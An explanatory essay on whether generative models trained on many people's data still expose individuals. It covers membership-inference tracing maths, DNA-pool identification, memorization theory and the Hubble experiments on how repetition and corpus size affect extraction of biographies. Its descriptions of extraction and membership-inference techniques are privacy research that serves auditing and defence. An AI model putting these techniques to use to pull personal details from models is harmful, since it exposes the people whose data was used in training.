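# Does training on many contributors erase individual identity from generative models?

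## The claim and four ways to test it

Generative models are programs that produce new text, images or speech after training on the work of very many people, such as forum posts, news articles, holiday photographs, paintings and audiobooks. A *contributor* is anyone whose writing, images or recordings are in the training data, or anyone the data describe or show. Many people believe that mixing so many people's data leaves no single contributor identifiable in the finished model.

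The best argument for this claim is that each person supplies very little of the training data and the model doesn't have room for everything. Someone who has published 100,000 words online supplies one fifty-millionth of a training set of five trillion words. The smaller version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has 8 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the words in such a training set. On this argument, training must keep what helps with many examples, such as grammar, widely known facts or the usual layout of a face, and lose whatever is peculiar to one person.

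### Who makes the claim

The fullest official version of the claim is a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Language models work on tokens, short chunks of text that are often smaller than a word. The name "Mia Müller" enters a model as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in other words, and training records only how likely each piece is to follow others in a given context. The commissioner concludes that this process brings a "loss of concrete characteristics and references to specific individuals". The paper also cites the Danish data protection authority, which compares a model to a statistical report that is compiled from personal data but contains only aggregates.

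The argument from fragments is weaker than it seems because information can lie in the order of the pieces, as it does in a printed book made from a few dozen reusable characters. If a model makes one particular order overwhelmingly likely, the small size of the pieces protects nobody. The commissioner acknowledges that attackers have occasionally made models reproduce training data, but doubts that this amounts to storing personal data in the legal sense, partly because such attacks take disproportionate effort. Germany's federal regulator has since emphasized instead that language models "can reproduce personal information verbatim and meaningfully from their training data" (BfDI, 2025).

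Developers usually claim something narrower. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) describes its models as "learning machines, not databases", and Anthropic writes in its notice on training that models "identify general patterns in text". When Meta planned to train on its European users' public posts, it made a similar statement in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), writing that the models look for patterns such as colloquial phrases, "not to identify a specific person or their information". That sentence describes the models' purpose, and a model built for another purpose might still identify people.

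These companies do not promise that a contributor will never appear in a model's output. OpenAI admits that its models repeat training content on rare occasions, more often when the content appears many times in the data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that answers may include personal information about people who appear repeatedly on the public internet. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates as one way to make reproduction less likely.

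Voice companies make the claim about sound. *Introducing AI-generated voices for Azure neural text to speech service* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft system trained on many speakers, with labels for traits such as gender, age and pitch. The user enters a combination of traits that did not occur in training, and a random component can stand in for traits the labels miss. The Microsoft team says the system can create voices that "do not sound like any speakers used in training". Listeners gave two new voices average quality ratings above 4.1, comparable to human recordings, but the team reported no comparison between the new voices and the training speakers. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, makes a similar promise in *This Voice Doesn't Exist*, saying that every click on its generator gives "a completely new voice that didn't exist before".

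The multi'vocal collective, a group of artists and programmers in Denmark, tried the idea out between 2015 and 2022. They set up a wooden recording box at festivals and universities, invited passers-by to read sentences into it, and trained speech synthesisers on the pooled recordings. In The Good Robot's *Re-imagining Voice Assistants with Stina Hasse Jørgensen and Frederik Juutilainen*, a podcast interview, Juutilainen recalls wondering whether many speakers would produce a multiplicity or "a complete distorted other". The collective found that a sound of breathing held the synthetic voice together, and that making the voice intelligible had become a hard problem again. The recordings were very messy, some with a metal concert in the background, so pooling alone does not explain the difficulty. *The generation of a multi'vocal voice* (Jørgensen, Baird and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports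 difficulties in making a diverse set of speakers audible with conventional methods.

In a smaller experiment with a cleaner result, Multivocal trained a speech model on one audiobook reader's recordings and a copy of them shifted down in pitch, labelling both as a single speaker. The model produced each sentence in one of the two voices rather than one halfway between, and always used the same voice for the same sentence. Two voices made from one reader are too few to generalise to thousands of speakers, but the result shows that pooling recordings does not guarantee that a model will blend them.

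### How training works

A generative model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To set them, a training program repeatedly hides part of an example, has the model predict it, measures the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error.

OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Suppose that early in training the model gives the word "right" a probability of 0.1. The usual measure of error for text, the *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Many image generators predict the noise added to a picture during training, and some speech models predict the next slice of sound, but they go through the same loop of predicting, measuring the error and adjusting.

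Across a training set of *N* examples, the aim is a low average loss:

*L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)]*

Here *w* stands for all the weights and *ℓᵢ* for the loss on example *i*. Each step replaces *w* with *w − η∇L(w)*, where *∇L(w)* is the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight and *η* is a small step size. In practice, the program estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step.

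All examples influence the same weights, so no set of weights belongs to one person the way a database row can. Each person's part is tiny in the sense that someone who supplied *n* of the *N* examples accounts for only *n/N* of the terms in the average.

A person's data can affect a model more than their share of the training average suggests. Examples that the model already predicts well change its weights little, while those it predicts badly, which tend to be the unusual ones, can change them a lot. A model without room to store all its training data can also still hold specific information about individuals. Researchers call the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights *memorization*, and getting that data out by querying the model *extraction*. The training procedure does not rule out memorization, so how much occurs has to be measured.

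### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Measuring whether a synthetic voice matches a real one, or a generated face matches a photographed one, requires comparing them numerically. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a voice, a face or a piece of text, arranged so that similar items lie close together. Embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, and a single number seldom has an identifiable meaning.

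Lecture slides from UC San Diego describe how engineers obtain x-vectors, a common way to represent a speaker's voice as a list of numbers. They train a neural network on recordings of many speakers to separate those speakers as well as possible. They then run a new recording through the network and combine its output across the whole sample into one list of numbers for that speaker. With more voices to separate, the network must pick up on more of what distinguishes them, so a large number of contributors helps it tell people apart.

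The usual comparison between two embeddings *a* and *b* is their *cosine similarity*:

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the product of the two embeddings' lengths, so that only their direction counts. The result runs from −1 to 1. For the two-entry embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the two point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0. When the embeddings come from voice recordings, researchers call the result *speaker similarity*. Scores depend on the network that made the embeddings, so no single value means "same person" everywhere, and 0.7 can be a convincing match with one network but unremarkable with another.

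### Reproduction, resemblance, detection and imitation

The claim that an individual "survives" in a model can mean at least four things, and people often use evidence about one to settle another.

*Reproduction* means that the model outputs a contributor's data exactly or almost exactly. For instance, someone types the opening line of an old blog post into a chatbot and gets back the next paragraph word for word, including the blogger's phone number. This is the sense closest to copying, and courts have begun to rule on whether memorization counts as a copy.

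*Resemblance* means that the output is recognisable as a particular contributor even though nobody asked for that person. The Scottish actress Gayanne Potter came across an AI voice on ScotRail trains that sounded like her own, and colleagues and clients thought it was her, according to RadioToday's *Gayanne Potter takes on AI over voice likeness rights*. David Greene, a former host at the US broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over a voice in its NotebookLM product. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge has overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint is legally insufficient even if its facts are true. The ruling lets the suit proceed but does not decide whose voice it is.

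*Detection* means that an outsider can tell that a person's data were used in training. An audiobook narrator may want to know whether a company trained a speech model on their recordings, whether or not the model sounds like them. Narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over such training, and both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Asking the developer may not help. Anthropic, for example, tells people who make privacy requests that it has limited ability to identify which training data relate to a specific individual.

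*Imitation* means that the model produces a person's voice, face or style on request, given a name or a sample. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's Voice Engine can recreate a voice from 15 seconds of recorded speech. Engineers call this *zero-shot voice cloning* when the speaker was not in the system's training data.

A model can protect people in one of these senses and expose them in another. Voice cloning is the clearest example. A model may never reproduce a training recording, yet still speak new sentences in the voice of anyone who supplies a short sample. That person need not have contributed training data, so a good clone is no evidence that the developer trained on their recordings. In one product line, ElevenLabs uses speaker embeddings to clone existing voices and samples new embeddings to create voices that it describes as never having existed.

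A likeness can be similarly misleading. In 2024 many listeners thought that Sky, a voice in ChatGPT, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different professional actress. If so, listeners recognised someone who had contributed nothing, because two people can sound alike. Conversely, statistical tests can show that someone's writing was in the training data even if the model never prints a line of it, since they can detect one person's share even in a plain average. And a chatbot that repeats a private citizen's address from a much-copied web page has reproduced data about that person, but could not write a letter in their style.

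Compared with these four meanings, the statements from companies and regulators are narrower than the popular claim. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss stored copies, which bears on reproduction. The Microsoft team and ElevenLabs discuss resemblance. The Hamburg commissioner addresses the legal question of whether the weights contain personal data, and treats tests for membership in the training set as irrelevant to it. None of them argues that a large number of contributors prevents imitation, and that argument would be hard for the voice companies to make because they sell imitation.

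One test in European data protection law does not depend on the number of contributors. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's national privacy regulators, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the data: that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a model with a hundred million contributors is not anonymous if an ordinary user can get one contributor's medical history out of it.

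## Why an average can still reveal who went into it

The Danish data protection authority compares a language model to a statistical report. That comparison is reassuring only if averages conceal the people behind them, and often they don't. When a report gives enough different averages for the same group, someone who already has a person's data can work out whether that person was in the group. Researchers call this *membership inference*, or tracing. It detects a person's presence in the group without reproducing their data.

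### The tracing test

Suppose that *n* people each supply *d* measurements, and someone publishes the *d* averages. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that the measurements are independent of one another, and rescale each so that it varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. Write *x₁, …, x_n* for the people's lists of measurements, *x̄* for the list of averages, and *μ* for the corresponding averages in the wider population. The tester has one person's list, *z*, and computes a score:

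*T = (z − μ) · (x̄ − μ)*

The first bracket holds the person's deviations from the population and the second holds the group's. The dot means the same as in the formula for cosine similarity. If the person is unusually tall and the group is very slightly taller than the population, height adds a little to the score. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) analyse this test in detail in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, and the main result takes only a few lines.

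The deviations of someone outside the group are independent of the group's, so their expected score is 0. The score still varies by chance. Each entry of *x̄ − μ* is an average over *n* independent people and has variance *1/n*. The score adds up *d* products, so its variance is *d/n* and its standard deviation is *√(d/n)*.

For person *i* inside the group, the average includes their own data:

*x̄ − μ = (1/n)(xᵢ − μ) + (1/n) × (the sum of everyone else's deviations)*

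Everyone else's part again contributes 0 on average. The person's own part contributes *(1/n)|xᵢ − μ|²*, the sum of their *d* squared deviations divided by *n*. Each squared deviation is 1 on average, so a member's expected score is *d/n*. The spread stays about the same as for a non-member when *n* is large. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between members and non-members is then

*(d/n) / √(d/n) = √(d/n)*

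In any single measurement, one person's effect on the average is much smaller than the random variation from other people. But across *d* measurements, that person's effects all shift the score in the same direction and add up in proportion to *d*, while the random variation partly cancels and grows only with *√d*.

The table applies this to a tester who sees equal numbers of members and non-members and sets the threshold halfway between the two expected scores. It includes 192 because some common voice embeddings have that many entries.

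| Measurements (*d*) | People (*n*) | Gap in standard deviations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 50.2% |
| 192 | 100 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 192 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | all but about 1 in 3.5 million |

How well a crowd protects its members depends on how many averages are published about it. With 192 averages, increasing the crowd from 100 people to 10,000 takes the tester's accuracy from fairly good to barely better than guessing. With a million averages, the tester can tell almost perfectly whether someone is among the 10,000.

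The gap is *√(d/n)* for a typical person. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, found that each individual's risk depends on that person's squared distance from the population mean, divided by *n*. Someone who deviates five times as much as usual on every measurement has a gap five times as large. In the third row of the table, that person's gap would be about 0.7 rather than 0.14.

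The test assumes that the averages are exact, the tester knows the population means, and the measurements are independent. It also assumes that the tester already has the person's data, in the same form in which it entered the average. That last requirement would stop a stranger who knows only a name, but not a narrator who has kept their own recordings and wants to know who used them.

### Finding one person's DNA in a pool

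Geneticists ran into this problem before machine learning researchers did. To find genes involved in a disease, they compare patients with other people at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. Many studies published only how frequent each variant was among their patients, partly to keep individual genomes private.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that such frequencies do not hide the participants. At each SNP they compared two distances:

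*D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|*

*Y* is the frequency of the variant in one person, which can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies of most of the genome. *Pop* is its frequency in a reference population, and *M* is its frequency in the mixture. If *Y* is 1, *Pop* is 0.30 and *M* is 0.31, then *D* is 0.70 − 0.69, or 0.01, a slight sign that the person is in the mixture. One such shift is too weak to be useful evidence on its own, so the team averaged *D* over all the SNPs and compared the result with its standard error. Like the inner product, this method works because many small effects add up.

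They tested this on real DNA from volunteers in HapMap, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. They made eight kinds of mixture. The simplest combined DNA from two people, one of whom supplied 10% or 1% of the total. Two others pooled equal amounts of DNA from 41 and 47 people, and the most complex added DNA from 184 more people to one of those pools. They then used commercial chips to read roughly 500,000 SNPs from each mixture.

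In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified all the members checked and flagged nobody who was absent. In the two most diluted mixtures, the pool of 41 or 47 people made up only 5% of the DNA, a little over 0.1% per person. (The paper gives the smallest share as below 0.1% in the abstract but as 0.15% to 0.25% in the results.) In the mixtures where the team tried using only 50,000 SNPs, the test separated members from non-members just as well. In simulations based on 1,423 people's genotypes, 50,000 SNPs were also enough to find one person among 1,000. This fits *√(d/n)*, which comes to about 7 standard deviations, although real SNPs are not all independent.

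The two-person mixtures did produce false alarms, for the parents and children of people whose DNA was present. Relatives scored about midway between members and strangers because their genomes deviate from the population in some of the same ways as the members' genomes. Azize and Basu's formula also covers tests that use a similar record instead of the original, where the signal depends on how well the two records' deviations align. A tester without the original recording of a speaker might therefore detect some signal using another recording of the same voice, but might also wrongly accuse a developer of training on that speaker when the data only included someone who sounds similar.

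Homer and colleagues also needed a reference population with the same ancestry as the mixture. With a poorly matched reference, the score could reflect shared ancestry instead of membership in the mixture.

The result surprised genomics researchers. The frequencies came from groups of patients, so proving that someone was in a group could reveal their diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, two major funders, responded by tightly restricting access to such statistics, according to Dwork, Smith and colleagues in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (2015).

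### Blurred averages and uncertain testers

An obvious defence is to publish averages that are slightly wrong. Dwork and colleagues asked whether tracing survives this, and they also gave the tester far less to work with, replacing the reference population with a single other person. In their version each person has *d* yes-or-no attributes, coded +1 and −1. With *q* for the distorted averages, *y* for the person under test and *z* for the random other person, the tester answers "in" when

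*y · q − z · q > √(8d ln(1/δ))*

Here *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of flagging a non-member. That limit holds however inaccurate the averages are, as long as *y* and *z* are drawn independently from the same population and the attributes are independent. Catching a member is harder because the number of attributes has to grow roughly with *n²* instead of *n*, so 10,000 people would require on the order of 100 million attributes. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the test will catch at least one member. Dwork and colleagues conclude that "aggregation should not be assumed to provide privacy on its own".

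Part of the mathematics comes from work on piracy. A publisher can give each buyer a copy with a different hidden pattern, designed so that if several buyers blend their copies to hide their identities, the publisher can still identify at least one of them from the blend. Computer scientists developed these *fingerprinting codes* in the 1990s without privacy in mind, but identifying who contributed to an average of people's data is much the same problem.

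Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, put the tester's difficulties into one condition. For bell-curve data, and ignoring constant factors, tracing requires

*d ≥ n + n²ρ² + n²/m*

where *ρ* is the size of the added noise relative to the normal variation between people, and *m* is the number of reference people available to the tester. With no noise and a large reference group, only the first term matters, and the condition matches the derivation above. Noise can make a great difference. In the last row of the table, adding noise a tenth as large as the variation between people would cut the gap from 10 standard deviations to about 1. It would also make each average ten times less precise than a sample of 10,000 people allows.

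Cleverer distortion doesn't avoid this trade-off. Gaucher and colleagues prove that if the averages are accurate enough and there are enough measurements, the test has a fair probability of finding at least one member, whatever method produced the averages. This is because the publisher doesn't know the exact population means either, and so can't choose errors that cancel the members' traces. The publisher can, however, limit how many people are exposed. Averaging a random 100 of the 10,000 people gives errors of about a tenth of the variation between people, and reveals nothing about the 9,900 left out.

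The condition above also assumes that the tester knows how the measurements are correlated. Haghifam and colleagues show that a tester who has to learn those correlations from reference data may need many more people than the original average contained, in some cases on the order of *n²*. Existing tests on trained models use only about as many reference examples as the model had training examples, so a weak result may be due more to the tester's limited knowledge of the correlations than to the contributors being safe from identification.

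### From an average to a trained model

Training a model also involves averaging. Each step computes an adjustment to the weights, or *gradient*, for every example in a batch and applies the average. In a batch of 1,000, each example contributes a thousandth of that average. But a gradient has one entry for each of the model's weights, often billions, so a tester who saw the average from a single step could have a very good chance of telling whether a particular example was in the batch.

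Gaucher and colleagues describe Cai, Wang and Zhang's version of the inner-product test for this setting. It replaces the person's deviation from the mean with a gradient, the direction in which changing the fitted numbers makes that person's data more probable. For the bell-curve data in the derivation, that gradient is *z − μ*, so the two tests are the same.

Putting 8 billion weights into *√(d/n)* doesn't establish that everyone is traceable, though. The weights are far from independent, and nobody knows the equivalent of *μ* in the simple test, which would be the weights the model would have had if it had trained on the whole population. Outsiders also usually see only the finished weights or the model's output, after many thousands of training steps. Practical membership inference on trained models therefore relies on other signals, such as a lower loss on examples the model has seen.

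Repeated fitting also makes people's influence unequal, because the examples that the model predicts worst push it hardest. For the usual text loss, the push on the model's score for the correct answer is *1 − p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. At *p* = 0.99 the push is 0.01, and at *p* = 0.1 it is 0.9. In a batch of 99 examples of the first kind and one of the second, that one example supplies nearly half of the total push. It will push just as hard the next time it comes up if the model still predicts it as badly.

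### Why rare cases can require memorization

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that ignoring such oddities and keeping to the general pattern can make a learner less accurate, even on new data.

Feldman's argument concerns classifiers, which attach labels such as "bird" to examples. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as particular species photographed from particular angles. A few of these are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a training set of *n* examples, many rare subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these make up around *1/n* of all data, so more examples of them will probably appear when the model is used. Others are so rare that the model will almost never encounter another example. Memorizing the label helps only in the first case, but one example is not enough to tell the two cases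 apart, so a learner has to memorize both to get the benefit.

Feldman defines memorization by comparing two training runs. The score for an example is the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. If the model is right 95% of the time with the example and 10% of the time without it, the score is 0.85. In the basic version of the theory, where all labels are correct, a learner pays for every one-off example it gets wrong:

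*extra error ≥ τ₁ × (number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)*

*τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]*

*E* stands for an average over the possible frequencies *α* of a subpopulation, and *τ₁* is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In this case, *τ₁* is about *0.47/n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that fails to fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which errs about 15% of the time.

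Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang support the theory. In standard image collections, including ImageNet, they found that the memorized examples were a mix of mislabelled pictures and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing these examples from training significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many unusual test pictures that a model got right largely because one similar picture was in its training data.

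The benefit of memorization is uneven. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, notes that some memorized examples have no significant effect on any test case, so their contributors are exposed for no gain in accuracy. Limiting memorization also harms some groups more than others. In another of Feldman's calculations, capping the memorization score at one half added about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples, but 3.5 points for an equally varied group with 10,000. People who are poorly represented in the data therefore lose the most accuracy under such limits, and their examples are also the most likely to be memorized without them.

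It is less certain how far this applies to generative models. The theorem is about labels, and a model can memorize that a picture shows a bird without being able to redraw the picture. Predicting the next token is also a kind of classification, so the argument plausibly extends to text, but Feldman's proof doesn't cover whole passages, faces or voices. Brown and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up that Feldman cites, show that for some kinds of data, near-optimal accuracy can require memorizing information about the entire example.

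The proof also assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation, and that the learner cannot infer the label from other data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, says it is unclear whether such results hold for more typical datasets. Repetition, as well as rarity, can cause a model to memorize a passage. Researchers can measure the effect of repetition with Hubble, a set of language models trained on text with passages inserted a known number of times.

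## How repetition, corpus size and model size decide what is memorized

Web pages that many sites copy also tend to be famous, widely quoted or easy to predict, so the number of copies may not be why a model recites one. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of repetition by choosing at random how often each inserted passage would appear in its models' training text. It also found that a model trained on more text memorized less of a passage that appeared the same number of times, which is the best evidence for the view that mixing many people's text protects them.

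### The Hubble experiment

The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each of these four combinations, they trained a standard model on the web text alone and a second model on the same text with extra passages added. The models closely follow the design of Meta's Llama 3.

The extra passages included text from old books and from Wikipedia articles about recent events, chats between people playing assigned characters, and questions from standard AI tests. Others were biographies. Most of the biographies described fictional people in a fixed template that gave a name, nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and long identification code. The rest were the openings of real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the applicants.

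Each passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. To keep the counts accurate, the team first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the passages.

Random assignment makes it possible to say that the copies caused the memorization. The biographies with 16 copies do not differ systematically from those with none, so the effect of the copies is simply

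*(average recall at 16 copies) − (average recall at 0 copies)*

The passages with no copies also show how much a model can guess. Even the standard models, which had seen none of the biographies, could often guess a fictional person's nationality from the name. Without a comparison group, such guesses would look like memorization.

The design failed for one set of test questions because many of them shared an opening sentence. Questions in the zero-copy group therefore closely resembled some of the training text, and the models with extra passages got more than half of them right, while the standard models got almost none. The method needs passages that are independent of one another, as the invented biographies largely are.

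Random assignment also let Wei and colleagues test whether a book's popularity affects memorization apart from the number of copies. They expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize, since other web pages discuss those books. With equal numbers of copies, the 1-billion-parameter models memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight difference.

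### More text, later text and larger models

Given the same number of copies of a passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion, for nearly every kind of passage and test. Wei and colleagues call this *dilution*. Memorization still increased with the number of copies in the larger corpus, but more slowly. The team trained only one model for each combination, so the evidence for dilution is that the pattern was consistent across many kinds of text, not that it was repeated across runs.

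A likely reason is that training on other text partly undoes each copy's effect on the weights. The 100-billion-token models went through 48,000 weight updates and the 500-billion-token models through 238,500. A passage with 16 copies therefore appeared about every 3,000 updates in the smaller corpus and about every 14,900 in the larger one, so each copy's effect had much longer to fade before the next copy appeared.

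The team tested directly whether memorization fades by training six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with the extra passages confined to one part of training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them by any measure the team used. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout. During training, recall rose while the passages kept appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined, even for passages with 256 copies.

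A developer could therefore reduce memorization by putting sensitive text early in training. That requires knowing which text is sensitive, and the team tried it only on the smaller model. Contributors can't control the order, and two people whose biographies appear equally often could have very different exposure depending on when the model trained on the copies.

Larger models memorized more. On the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more on every task at the same number of copies, and the effect was measurable after fewer copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports more word-for-word memorization in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 1-billion-parameter one trained under the same conditions.

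A larger model's greater capacity explains why it can memorize more in total, but not why it needs fewer copies of a text to memorize it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) traced part of this difference to interference from other training text between repetitions. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with rare examples of an invented task, which the models could not have learned elsewhere. In small models, updates for ordinary text disturbed the weights that the rare examples had just changed, while in larger models they mostly left those weights alone, so the next example could build on the last.

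In Hubble, a larger corpus both reduces a passage's share of the text and spaces its copies further apart. Huang and colleagues also separated these two effects. When they kept the share the same but supplied the examples in larger, less frequent groups, the models learned the task less well, so spacing matters even when the share doesn't change. This supports the explanation for dilution only indirectly, because the task was a general rule rather than one person's details.

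Models may also get better at memorizing as training goes on. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on random strings of 100 ones and zeros, which contain no pattern to learn. Larger models needed fewer presentations of a string to memorize it. When they replaced all the strings halfway through training, the models memorized the new ones faster than they had the old ones, and the largest one-layer model learned some after a single presentation. By the end, the models had lost the original strings. If language models behave the same way, a person is more exposed when text about them appears late in training, because the model memorizes it faster and has less time to lose it.

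### One person's share of the corpus

The table uses a 100-token biography as its example because the insertions in Hubble averaged about 98 tokens. It shows how much of the training text the biography makes up and how often the biography recurs during training.

| Corpus (tokens) | Copies | Tokens about the person | Share of corpus | Updates between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 16 | 1,600 | 1 in 62.5 million | about 3,000 |
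| 500 billion | 16 | 1,600 | 1 in 312.5 million | about 14,900 |
| 500 billion | 80 | 8,000 | 1 in 62.5 million | about 3,000 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent the text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their two corpus sizes show the direction of the effect but not its exact rate. If only relative frequency mattered, 80 copies in the larger corpus would be as risky as 16 in the smaller one, but the team did not test 80 copies.

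A person's share of the corpus is also a poor guide to risk on its own. Suppose a novelist's one book, 160,000 tokens long, appears once in the 100-billion-token corpus. It supplies 1 token in 625,000, a hundred times as much as the 16 copies of the biography. But each passage of the novel appears only once, and tests for whether a passage was in Hubble's training text do little better than guessing for passages that appeared once. The text of the biography is much more likely to be reproduced.

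The popular claim conflates the number of contributors, the total amount of text, and the number of copies of text by or about one person. Hubble varied the last two but not the number of contributors. A corpus of 100 billion tokens could come from a million people who wrote 100,000 tokens each, or from 100 million people who wrote 1,000 each. In both cases, 16 copies of a biography would make up the same share of the corpus and have the same spacing. Nothing in the results suggests that having more contributors would protect the person better if the total amount of text stayed the same. Extra contributors help by adding text, and only as long as they do not also add copies of text by or about that person.

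The models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three test sets more accurately when the question and its answer had appeared even once in the training data. How much memorization a study finds also depends on how it tests for it. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave clearly more probability to Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data than it would have without those copies. It showed a measurable tendency to continue passages word for word from their first 50 tokens only when there were at least 16 copies.

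### Recovering a biography

Wei and colleagues tested the biographies by withholding one detail and trying to get it from the model. In one version the attacker knew everything else in the biography. In others the attacker knew only what came before the missing detail, only the name and nationality, or only the name. The model either chose from ten candidate answers (fifteen for email addresses) or wrote the answer itself.

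When attackers knew most of a biography, they recovered the rest with close to 100% accuracy at just 16 copies, using the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. This was true of both the invented biographies and the court cases. With only a name, accuracy on the invented biographies fell sharply. (The court cases were too irregular for that test.)

The difference fits the way language models learn, because a question that repeats the original wording gives the model the context in which it learned the answer. When given only the name and nationality, the model generally did worse on details from later in the biography, where the question departed further from the original text. Someone who already has most of the document, such as a former employer with an old CV, is therefore better placed to extract a missing detail than a stranger who has only a name.

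The model could produce email addresses under every kind of question, but when given only the name and nationality, it chose the right occupation less than half the time, even for heavily copied biographies. It could complete the identification code when given the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, it wrote a generic sentence instead. Wei and colleagues treat their results as a minimum, because information the model failed to produce may still be in its weights, and a better question might retrieve it.

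The chats tested whether a model would reveal something that the text only implied. Each chat came from a person playing a character, such as a blonde dancer who volunteered at animal shelters and hated country music. The training text included the chat under a random username but left out the character's description. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models picked the right description about as often as chance. Given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens picked the right username up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies in the training text, compared with 10% by chance.

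The models had memorized the conversations and could reproduce a person's words much more easily than they could draw conclusions about the person. This test of inference is limited because the models had little training in following instructions or reasoning about a question. A user could also extract a memorized chat and work out the character by reading it.

### When the copies are not exact

Web pages about a person usually give the same facts in different words, rather than repeating one paragraph 16 times. A local politician, for example, may have a council page, a dozen news reports and a profile on a party website. To imitate this, Wei and colleagues had another language model replace each copy of an invented biography with a different rewrite that kept all the details. They then trained new models on the rewrites.

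Rewriting gave limited protection against an attacker who knew everything but one detail. The 8-billion-parameter model still chose the right answer 89% of the time, down from 100%. When the attacker knew only the name and the number of copies was high, the model trained on rewritten versions revealed more than the one trained on exact copies. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model learns the facts about a person from varied wording, whereas it learns a string of words from exact copies. The smaller model did not show the same pattern, and could not write out the details when given only a name.

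Removing duplicates from the training text may not protect people. Software can find exact copies easily, but if it leaves ten paraphrases behind, a large model may still learn to connect a person's name with facts about them. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates, reworded templates and pages with much the same content survive even aggressive cleaning. According to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Shilov and colleagues found that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one.

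As models become more capable, training on a paraphrase may become more like training on the original text again. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that different texts with the same meaning produced increasingly similar directions of weight update in more capable models. They also found that texts with nearly the same meaning become much more common once a corpus reaches hundreds of billions of tokens.

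Dilution may protect some people less in practice than it did in Hubble, which held the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew. A developer who collects five times as much web text will probably also collect more pages about the same people. The extra text may still help someone mentioned on one obscure page, but for someone whose details appear all over the web, the number of copies could grow as fast as the corpus. Developers may also train on the same text more than once, which repeats even a page that has no duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes this as a necessity now that developers have used up the best public text.

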